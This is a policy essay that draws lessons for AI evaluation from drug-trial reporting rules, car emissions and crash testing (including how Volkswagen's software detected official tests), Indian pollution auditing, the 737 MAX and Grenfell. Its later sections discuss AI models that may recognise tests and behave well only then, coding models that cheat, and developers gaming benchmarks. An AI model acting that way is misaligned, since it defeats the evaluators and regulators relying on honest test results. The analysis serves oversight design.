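CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials, which an international group of researchers and journal editors first published in 1996. Its items include how the researchers chose the sample size, how they assigned patients to treatments, and how many patients dropped out at each stage. Hundreds of journals endorse it, but endorsing it may only mean recommending it in the instructions to authors.

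*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that didn't on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant on 5. One of the largest differences was in allocation concealment, which means that the staff enrolling patients can't find out which treatment the next patient will get and so can't steer healthier people towards the new drug. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately.

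None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors anyway. Three of the review's five authors also led the group that maintains the checklist, but they still concluded that reporting remained poor even in journals that endorsed it. They could not find out how often editors checked that researchers had followed the checklist, so the review measures the effect of a mostly unenforced norm.

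Later work suggests that such a norm improves reporting slowly and only partly. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* cites a finding that 263 of 469 trials from 2009 (56%) included the recommended diagram of patient numbers, 13 years after the checklist first appeared. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*, which covers trials of a dietary fibre, found that reporting improved significantly on 15 of 36 items after the checklist's 2010 edition. That comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from a general trend toward more careful reporting over the same years. The introduction to the *CONSORT 2025 statement* still calls the completeness of trial reports inadequate.

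A checklist like this would suit AI evaluations in some respects, because it takes little effort to follow and doesn't stop anyone from using a better test. But CONSORT could include an item on describing allocation concealment because statisticians already agreed on why concealment mattered and how to do it. AI evaluators similarly agree on stating the number of attempts or the model version. They agree much less on how to test for deception, so a checklist item on that could only call for an explanation of what they did.

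### Who could withhold something

The medical rules differ most in what happened to people who ignored them. Researchers who didn't register a trial risked losing publication in a leading journal, and all 25 of the later trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied were registered. Companies seeking approval for a drug needed the FDA's goodwill, and sponsors reported results for all 41 trials covered by the 2007 law that Zou and colleagues examined. In the much wider set of trials that DeVito and colleagues studied, the main threat was a fine that regulators never imposed, and fewer than half of the trials reported results on time.

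The groups aren't alike, so the consequences can't explain all of the difference. Companies seeking approval have departments for dealing with regulators, whereas a university researcher may have nobody to help. The heart trials' funder also promoted registration. But the pattern is what one would expect if people comply when they need something from whoever is checking.

For AI, the obvious time to check that developers have reported their tests is before release. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report before they put a model on the market, when a delay would hurt them most. Sponsors of US drug trials must report their results a year after data collection ends, when a company with a failed drug has little left to gain from the FDA. AI regulators can also work out who is covered more easily than the FDA can, since the Code's safety chapter is meant for only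 a handful of providers. A few officials could easily check whether each provider had sent its report. Judging whether the tests in it could have detected a dangerous ability would take far more expertise, as the bisphenol A dispute showed.

Outsiders can do some of the simpler checking. DeVito and colleagues built a public website, updated daily, that lists every overdue trial and ranks the sponsors. A similar site for AI could list what each developer promised in its safety framework and which of the promised results it had published. It would work only if developers made their promises specific enough to check.

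## What happened when car makers knew the test in advance?

Regulators and insurers publish their car tests in detail, and there are independent data on how the same cars later perform on the road. Under Europe's old fuel test, official carbon dioxide emissions fell about three times as much as emissions on the road. Volkswagen programmed its diesels to recognise a pollution test. Car makers made narrow changes in response to a US crash test, but drivers of cars that did well in it are less likely to die in real crashes.

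### Tuning a car for the laboratory

The EU measured cars on the New European Driving Cycle until a new test began to replace it in 2017. The car stood on rollers and followed a fixed speed profile while instruments measured its exhaust. Carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions are proportional to the fuel burnt, so the same test gave the official fuel consumption. The fixed conditions made results repeatable and comparable, but they also let engineers prepare cars specifically for the test.

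The test cycle was gentle, with slow acceleration, long stretches at a steady speed, low test weights and a "cold start" at 85°F (29°C), as Gardner Web's *Gap Grows Between European Test and Real-World Fuel Economy* reports. Companies could legally make it gentler still by using low-resistance tyres, aligning the wheels favourably, charging the battery before the test and storing the car somewhere warm, according to TNO (2012), a Dutch research organisation. Charging the battery before the test does not benefit the driver. The European Environment Agency's *Flexibilities in the NEDC test* also describes a preliminary "coast-down" test, in which testers let the car roll freely on a track to find out how much resistance the laboratory rollers should imitate. A car that rolled unusually well on the track got an easier laboratory test.

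The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, has compared official emissions values with road data since 2012. Its report *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight European countries and found that real emissions exceeded official ones by about 8% for new cars in 2001 and 39% in 2017. Official emissions fell 30% over that period, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding the gap to each figure gives roughly 184 and 165 grams on the road, a drop of 10%.

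Some of the gap in any one year would exist even if car makers didn't exploit the test. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the evidence, lists driving style, traffic, wind, rain and hills as causes, as well as leeway in the official procedure. But Europe didn't become hillier or wetter between 2001 and 2017, so these outside causes explain the gap's growth much less well. An earlier ICCT report also found that the gap rose sharply when makers redesigned a model, which is when engineers have the best chance to tune it for the test. Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, but Tietge and colleagues expect that bias to stay constant, which would not affect the trend.

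Binding targets gave car makers more reason to tune cars for the test. After about ten years of slow progress under voluntary commitments, the EU set CO₂ limits with financial penalties in 2009, and the yearly fall in official emissions went from about 1% to 3%. The penalties can't fully explain the gap between official and real-world emissions, which had already begun to grow faster in 2007. Some countries also taxed cars by their official emissions, so a low figure helped sell a car even if its maker faced no fine.

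### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen went beyond lawful tuning. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues examined the software that controlled its diesel engines. The software treated each journey as a possible test if temperatures and air pressure at the start were within a wide range. It then tracked how far the car had travelled and the time since it first exceeded a set speed, and compared the two with stored curves drawn around the profiles of official tests. In ordinary traffic, a car soon travelled too far, or not far enough, to fit a given curve, and the software ruled out that test for the rest of the journey. Once it had ruled out every stored test (up to seven in later versions), it switched to its road settings.

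The switch changed fuel injection and the amount of exhaust the engine recirculated. Recirculation reduces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to asthma and other respiratory illness, but it produces more soot and wears out the soot filter. According to a New York State complaint cited by Contag and colleagues, Volkswagen's filter lasted 50,000 miles at normal load, when the rules required 120,000. The software was heavily biased towards classifying a journey as a test, because missing a real test could have exposed the fraud, while mistaking a road journey for a test only wore out the filter slightly sooner.

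Such a device can be much cruder. Contag and colleagues report that General Motors' Cadillacs in the early 1990s ran a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because it was off during official tests. They also found that a Fiat 500X cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often beginning 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, while the European laboratory cycle took about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test.

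Outsiders exposed Volkswagen almost by accident. The ICCT wanted to test diesel cars sold in America to show European legislators that low nitrogen oxide emissions were feasible, according to CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University. The award for the project was about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third mostly stayed within the limit, but on hills it emitted about ten times the limit. The two worst cars were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen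 vehicles* (2015).

The road results alone could not rule out faulty cars or unusually hard routes. But both Volkswagens passed comfortably on the official cycle at the California regulator's laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The researchers had also checked all three cars for fault codes. Cold engines normally pollute more, and the road tests began with warm ones, so the warm starts should have made emissions lower on the road. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

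They delivered their report in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. In September 2015, after the authorities demanded an explanation, it admitted to California's regulator that it had used the device. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* covers roughly 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008, some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit. The official test had therefore missed the problem for about six years. A week after the announcement, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add checks for such devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

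Other car makers may have cheated as Volkswagen did. For diesels built before road testing began in Europe, the ICCT found "suspicious" levels of nitrogen oxides in 77 to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the data. It considers a prohibited device likely at these levels. However, the ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading isn't enough to establish what a car's software does.

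### After Europe changed its tests

From 2017, the EU phased in the WLTP, a laboratory test with stricter and more detailed conditions, and began measuring pollutants on real roads. A 2018 EU regulation allows some tolerances that the laboratory test needs but discourages exploiting them. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry meters that record their fuel use. The European Environment Agency's latest cleaned data from these meters cover about 9 million cars.

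The new procedure narrowed the gap but did not close it. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used drivers' records from a German website to track the gap under both procedures. Under the old one, it rose from 4% in 2001 to around 37% in 2016. Under the new one, it was about 11 to 12% for cars from 2021 to 2023. Data from the on-board meters, which also cover company cars, showed a gap of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. These figures depend on the method. ICCT (2024) had calculated 14.1% for 2022 from the same website. Both sources show a slow rise, so the new procedure may be starting to lose accuracy, as the old one did. The CO₂ data can't show whether road testing reduced nitrogen oxides.

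Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that owners can charge, did far worse. Their real emissions exceeded the official value by 265% in 2021 and 401% in 2023. Díaz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the procedure's assumption about how much of their distance people drive on electricity. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and none on its battery. If the rules assume 80% electric driving, the official figure is 0.2 × 150 = 30 grams. If owners drive only 30% of the distance on electricity, the real figure is 0.7 × 150 = 105 grams, a gap of 250%, even though every laboratory measurement was accurate.

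The meters revealed this error, but regulators still have to correct it. The EU plans to change the assumption in 2027, and car makers are lobbying to cancel the change, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by T&E, which campaigns for cleaner transport. T&E reports that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in the official test. Official emissions had fallen since the previous year, while emissions on the road had risen.

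The errors also distort the EU's measure of progress. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average official emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 15%. Fully electric cars produced almost all of the real improvement. Excluding them, the official average fell by 16% and the real average by 1%.

### Strengthening the side that hits the barrier

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, rates cars by crashing them. By 2012 almost every car did well in its older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. People were still dying in frontal crashes, so the IIHS added a "small overlap" test. In this test, only the outer 25% of the car's front hits a rigid barrier, at 40 miles per hour, as when the front corner of a car hits a tree. That impact largely bypasses the structures that normally absorb a crash's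 energy.

No law required cars to pass the test, but ratings affect sales, and makers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned the top rating, "good", according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

The IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened.

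Some of the differences had causes other than the test. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals strengthen the driver's side anyway, and small differences could be chance. In a third case, the structure held up equally well on both sides, but the dummy's head slipped between two airbags. Tuning to the test is a more convincing explanation for the RAV4, because its passenger side did about as well as its driver side in the older 40% test. Car makers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that older test on the right-hand side of the car. Only the IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so makers had no similar reason to strengthen both sides against it.

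Toyota acknowledged that it had started with the driver's side instead of waiting to redesign both sides, according to *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*. The IIHS had encouraged this as a short-term measure. It was a sensible way to protect drivers sooner, but a buyer could easily have assumed that a good rating covered the passenger too.

The IIHS then began rating the passenger's side. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that in the first official round, one of 13 cars was rated acceptable and two marginal, though all 13 had top driver-side ratings. By 2023, virtually every car the IIHS tested was rated good on both sides. The IIHS already avoided the problem in its roof-strength test by choosing the side at random, as Mays explains in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*. Makers know everything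 about the procedure in advance except the side, so they have to reinforce both.

### Better ratings and fewer deaths

The small-overlap test appears to have saved lives as well as improved scores. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) describes a study of driver deaths in US frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. Compared with drivers of cars rated poor, drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die, those in cars rated acceptable were 11% less likely, and those in cars rated marginal were 5% less likely. The step from acceptable to good therefore added little benefit.

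Crash databases don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study covered all frontal crashes. Earlier IIHS research had found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in the older test were small-overlap crashes. If small-overlap crashes also accounted for a quarter of the deaths in this study, and the better structures helped only in those crashes, the risk of death in small-overlap crashes would have had to fall by 0.12/0.25, or 48%.

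That is possible, but it is a large effect for one test. The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and similar characteristics and for the car's type and weight. But newer cars tend to have both better ratings and other safety improvements, and the adjustment may not have separated their effects. The IIHS also has an interest in showing that its test works. Still, the study compares ratings with deaths, which a car maker can't reduce just by preparing a car for the laboratory.

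### Which of these conditions do AI evaluations meet?

Car makers tuned their products for both the fuel test and the crash test. A stronger frame protects a driver in a real crash of the same kind, whereas charging the battery before the fuel test lowers only the test result. A fixed test is much safer when the cheapest way to pass it also reduces the harm. The IIHS also replaced or extended its tests when most cars passed, while until 2017 the EU used a test cycle it had last amended in the 1990s. In both cases, outsiders had road data that could contradict the official result.

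AI evaluations vary in how closely they track harm. A novice's attempt at a simulated attack tracks it much more closely than a multiple-choice biology test, which a developer can pass by teaching the model to refuse familiar questions. As with the plug-in hybrids, an accurate measurement can still produce a badly wrong estimate if the protocol is based on a false assumption about users. An AI evaluation could go wrong in the same way if its protocol assumed that attackers give up after one attempt.

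Evaluators update AI tests much faster than Europe updated its driving cycle. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath within a year of adding its hardest problems, and OpenAI rebuilt a hacking benchmark from recent software flaws. A law that required one version of a test could remove that advantage. The roof-strength test suggests a compromise in which a written protocol sets the range of tasks and the scoring, but the evaluator draws the actual tasks at random on the day of the test.

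Field data are the weakest point, because developers hold most records of how people use their models. Outsiders therefore can't check test results against ordinary use, as the ICCT did with drivers' fuel logs. For common failures, such as cheating by coding models, regulators could require developers to report rates from ordinary use and compare them with test results. Privacy would limit what they could collect, as it does in Europe, where garages and inspectors may retrieve data from a car's fuel meter only if the owner consents.

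It is harder to check whether evaluations reduce the rarest harms. The IIHS could compare death rates because many people die in frontal crashes every year. Suppose better evaluations halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the evaluations had helped. Regulators would have to rely on lesser events, such as attempted misuse and break-ins during tests, and judge how well those predict something worse.

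### Is a model that recognises a test like a defeat device?

Volkswagen's software and a language model can both use features of a public test to tell it from ordinary use. A model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test would also err on the side of caution, as the software did. A fairly realistic test wouldn't catch such a model, because any remaining sign of a test would make it behave well. Evaluators would need a test as ordinary as a drive through Los Angeles, such as one made of tasks taken from real use.

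The comparison does not hold for intent. People at Volkswagen chose to use the device, and regulators could punish the company for it. A model might learn to act differently in tests without anyone at the developer wanting that, so a ban on deliberate cheating would not be enough. The cars were also designed to switch engine settings when they recognised a test, while the evidence that recognising a test changes a language model's behaviour is mixed.

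Investigators also had better tools for cars than researchers have for language models. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software for Volkswagen's test-detection curves and found a potential defeat device in 406. A language model has no comparable block of code to search for. Researchers can detect signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity, but they must then show that this recognition changes what the model does.

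Road measurement is also harder to copy in AI evaluation. Thompson and colleagues could drive a car up a mountain and measure the same gas as the laboratory did, with little risk to anyone. An evaluator can safely give a model ordinary office work to see whether it cheats, but can't release it to real criminals to see whether they succeed in building a weapon.

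## Does it matter who does the testing and who pays?

Official tests missed Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software for years, until a university team with no stake in the result exposed it. An experiment in India gives stronger evidence that the tester's independence matters. Pollution auditors reported far more honestly once they stopped depending on the factories they audited, although the pollution limits stayed the same. Disasters in aviation and construction support this conclusion, but in those cases public bodies also failed to act on what they knew.

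### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Each audit team must include members with particular scientific degrees and renew its certificate every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator can decertify auditors who file inaccurate reports. But each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

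*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 of these plants. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Among plants that reported a price, the average was about 24,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers randomly placed about half the plants under a new arrangement for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to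 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Towards the end, the colleges measured pollution at a sample of plants in both groups. Under the normal arrangement, auditors had reported 84.5% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 55.7% of the repeat readings were. The difference, about 29 percentage points, was false passes. Auditors also seem to have chosen numbers just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Under the new arrangement, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5 percentage points.

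Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the new scheme than at plants in the other group. The result therefore can't be due to more honest firms choosing to join the scheme.

The plants in the group with the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Part of the difference comes from a few extreme readings in the other group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within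 the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Both groups had the same emission limits and methods of measurement. Detailed rules on auditors' degrees and rotation had not produced honest reporting, but the regulator achieved it under the new arrangement without tightening any limits. A government could write that arrangement into law as easily as the old one, so the result is not an argument against codification. It suggests that rules on who chooses, pays and checks the tester can matter more than further detail about the test.

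Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, an auditor known for leniency would win business despite some repeat checks. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but they didn't randomise that comparison. A government that copied only the random assignment shouldn't expect the full benefit.

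Pollution audits are also easier to check than most AI evaluations, because another team can measure the same chimney. A second team could repeat an AI evaluation on a saved copy of the model, which would catch invented results. But if both teams used a method too weak to reveal a dangerous ability, they would both miss it. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence about honesty, but much weaker evidence about whether a test is any good.

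### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft under a detailed code, and delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees, who check designs on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX this way. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA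 knew about the session, but the committee found that they had not told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

Delegation was only one of the causes. The committee also described FAA managers overruling their own engineers after Boeing objected to safety demands, so keeping the work inside the FAA would not have removed Boeing's influence. A separate committee, appointed by the US transportation secretary, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound.

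Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts for it, and supervisors who interfere with these employees can face fines. Before the agency delegates findings on critical design features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. The manufacturer still employs the people who check its work, so these reforms resemble the protections in the Gujarat rulebook more than the Gujarat experiment.

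In September 2025 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue final safety certificates for some newly built 737 MAX aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. This lets the FAA regularly compare what Boeing's staff find with what its own staff find on the same product, a chance AI regulators lack.

### Cladding tests before the Grenfell fire

In June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The tower had recently been covered in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (September 2024) found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and the insulation behind them.

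British fire testing had detailed written procedures. In one test, testers build a section of wall several metres high, light a fire at its base and record the temperature further up. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, failed this test in early 2014. In May it tried again, with fire-resistant boards added near some of the temperature sensors, and passed. The test report did not mention the boards. The Inquiry found that staff at the Building Research Establishment, the formerly government-owned laboratory that ran the test, had been complicit.

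Arconic, which made the panels used on Grenfell Tower, had tested them in two forms. The form used at Grenfell, which builders fold into a box shape and hang on rails, performed much worse. Arconic withheld that result from the British Board of Agrément, which certified building products for a fee, and the Board issued a certificate that did not distinguish between the two forms. The Inquiry blamed the Board's incompetence as well as Arconic's dishonesty, and said the Board had not managed the conflict between attracting customers and being rigorous.

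The United Kingdom Accreditation Service assessed both the laboratory and the Board, but the Inquiry found that its assessments lacked rigour and relied too much on the candour of the bodies it assessed.

Independent funding for tests would not have been enough to prevent the Grenfell Tower fire. In 2001, sixteen years before the fire, the British government itself commissioned a large fire test on panels with a polyethylene core. No commercial client was involved, and the test showed the danger clearly, as the panels burned violently. But the government kept the result confidential and did not tighten its rules.

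The Inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator certify products, that certificates include all supporting test results, and that manufacturers be required to disclose a product's full testing history. Disclosing the full history would have exposed Celotex's earlier failure. In 2025 the government accepted the idea of a single regulator but declined to let it test and certify products, arguing that it would then have to police its own certificates.

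The Inquiry could compel witnesses and read internal emails, so its account of how the tests went wrong is unusually detailed. But investigators look closely at certification mostly after a disaster, and nobody held a comparable inquiry into products that were tested honestly for paying customers. Grenfell therefore shows how a paid tester can fail, while the Gujarat experiment is better evidence that letting customers choose and pay their tester causes such failures.

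### What AI proposals borrow from other fields

AI evaluation currently resembles Gujarat's normal arrangement. Evaluators "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them", according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lets developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to decide what is meaningful. Developers will also hire their own auditors under the Illinois law.

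*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a fuller system, in which auditors would use confidential information about a company's models, security and decisions to check its claims and compare its practices with the law and best practice. Audits would provide one of four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The scale is useful because readers could tell from it whether an auditor would have noticed the AI equivalent of Celotex's hidden boards, such as a developer supplying a safer version of the model than the one it plans to release.

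Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" to keep auditors honest, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US public companies. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. It decides who can audit, investigates bad work and sets fines. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Duflo and colleagues note that legislators did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former chairmen of the US securities regulator had supported the idea. The board therefore provides something like Gujarat's repeat checks, but without the random assignment or central pay. Two decades of inspection have not solved the problem of bad audits. In 2023, the board's inspectors found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, though the overall rate is probably lower because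 inspectors choose many audits that look risky.

Brundage and colleagues recognise part of this gap. They want standard terms that stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell such audits, so they have an interest in the market, although they also propose rules that would constrain it.

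Other proposals go further on payment. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, as quoted in the California Assembly's analysis of SB 813, suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. It would also let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report, subject to limits on confidential information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat design. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits. However, the fees would be "opt-in", and a developer that wanted a lenient auditor would have the most reason to stay out.

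| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, normal | Plant | Plant | Regulator, but rarely in practice |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random draw | Central pool | Colleges, which repeat 20% of readings |
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | State officials can read the reports |
| Brundage and colleagues | Developer, with limits on shopping | Developer for now; alternatives under study | Oversight board |
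| Federation of American Scientists | Clearinghouse | Pool of industry fees | Clearinghouse, through accreditation |

Aviation is the usual model for giving a regulator power over releases. Amodei would let either a government agency or private organisations test frontier models, with the government authorising and inspecting the private testers. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called such an agency "a DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences. He said it would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Private testers would shorten the queues. The FAA also delegates work partly because it can't do everything itself, but the 737 MAX shows the danger of delegating to people whose careers depend on the applicant.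 If governments use private testers to save time, the rules on who selects and pays them become more important.

In 2025, Microsoft published case studies it had commissioned on testing in eight fields. In aviation and medicine, regulators use tests to decide whether a product can go on sale. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, experts told Microsoft, people may use tests more to find weaknesses than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft develops AI and would probably find the second approach less burdensome, but the distinction is sound. A company has more reason to skew a test that can block a sale than one that only helps its engineers find what to fix, so tests that can block a sale need stronger protection from the company's influence.

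The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, who co-wrote the CDT paper, has also said that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools.

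The Gujarat results support Bogen. In the year before the experiment, the state's regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants. Honest reports reduced pollution most where they could lead to severe penalties, and hardly changed the number of readings within the limit. In Britain, an honest fire test in 2001 changed nothing because the government did not act on it. Some lawmakers have tried to connect audits to consequences. Under a draft federal bill from June 2026, described in the California Assembly's analysis, a federal centre could refer problems to the attorney general. Developers would hire a licensed verifier twice a year, so the verifier would still be working for the company it might report.

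### Few evaluators

Random assignment in Gujarat drew on dozens of audit firms. If only two organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and one has just worked for the developer, only one is left to assign. Conflict-of-interest rules like California's will shrink the pool further. Giving testers deep access to a model also raises security problems. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an argument by Carly Tryens, published by the auditing institute AVERI, that new audit rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

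One answer is to pay for more evaluators. *Position Statement*, from the European think tank interface, recommends that the EU's AI Office accredit evaluators and that governments support the evaluation market with grants and competitions. This would take time, and accreditation is only as reliable as the body that grants it, as the Grenfell Tower fire showed. For the most sensitive subjects, government laboratories that already hold the relevant secrets may be the only sensible testers.

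The small number of developers also makes it easier for a regulator to catch falsified results. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten readings and a regulator independently rechecks each with a 20% chance. The chance that none of the ten is rechecked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An AI evaluator that falsified one result in each of five evaluations would escape about 33% of the time if each result had the same chance of being rechecked. But if ten developers release two models each per year, there are only 20 evaluations, and a regulator could recheck the most important result in every one. It could also compare the price of each evaluation with the cost of the computing it required, since in Gujarat the low price was a sign that auditors were not doing the work.

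### Models that change within months

AI developers may replace a model within months and adjust it more often than that, whereas an aircraft design can stay in service for decades. Brundage and colleagues say some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. A slow approval process might therefore certify a model just as the developer replaces it.

They propose stating the conditions under which a finding holds and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review what changes slowly, such as who can stop a release, at regular intervals. New models and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor what changes daily. Evaluators who work inside AI companies may be well placed to notice such changes if they keep their independence.

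In Boeing's original design for the 737 MAX, the flight-control software MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not know. An AI developer could likewise have its model assessed and then give it more tools or a larger computing budget. Requiring developers to report such changes to the evaluator would be more useful than issuing a certificate with a fixed expiry date, but it would rely on developers to be honest about which changes mattered. Letting the evaluator inspect logs directly would reduce that reliance.

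### No accident record

Aviation regulators can compare a designer's predictions with decades of flights and crashes. Their guidance says a catastrophic failure should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI evaluators have no similar record of catastrophes, and ordinary testing can't substitute for one. If a model behaves safely in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, so evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure to show a rate below one in a million. That result would apply only to the kinds of situation they had tested, and attackers look for kinds they hadn't.

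Less serious incidents, such as the break-ins during tests in 2026, can fill in part of the missing record, as near misses do in aviation. Amodei wants developers to promptly report safety incidents in the four risk areas his proposal covers.

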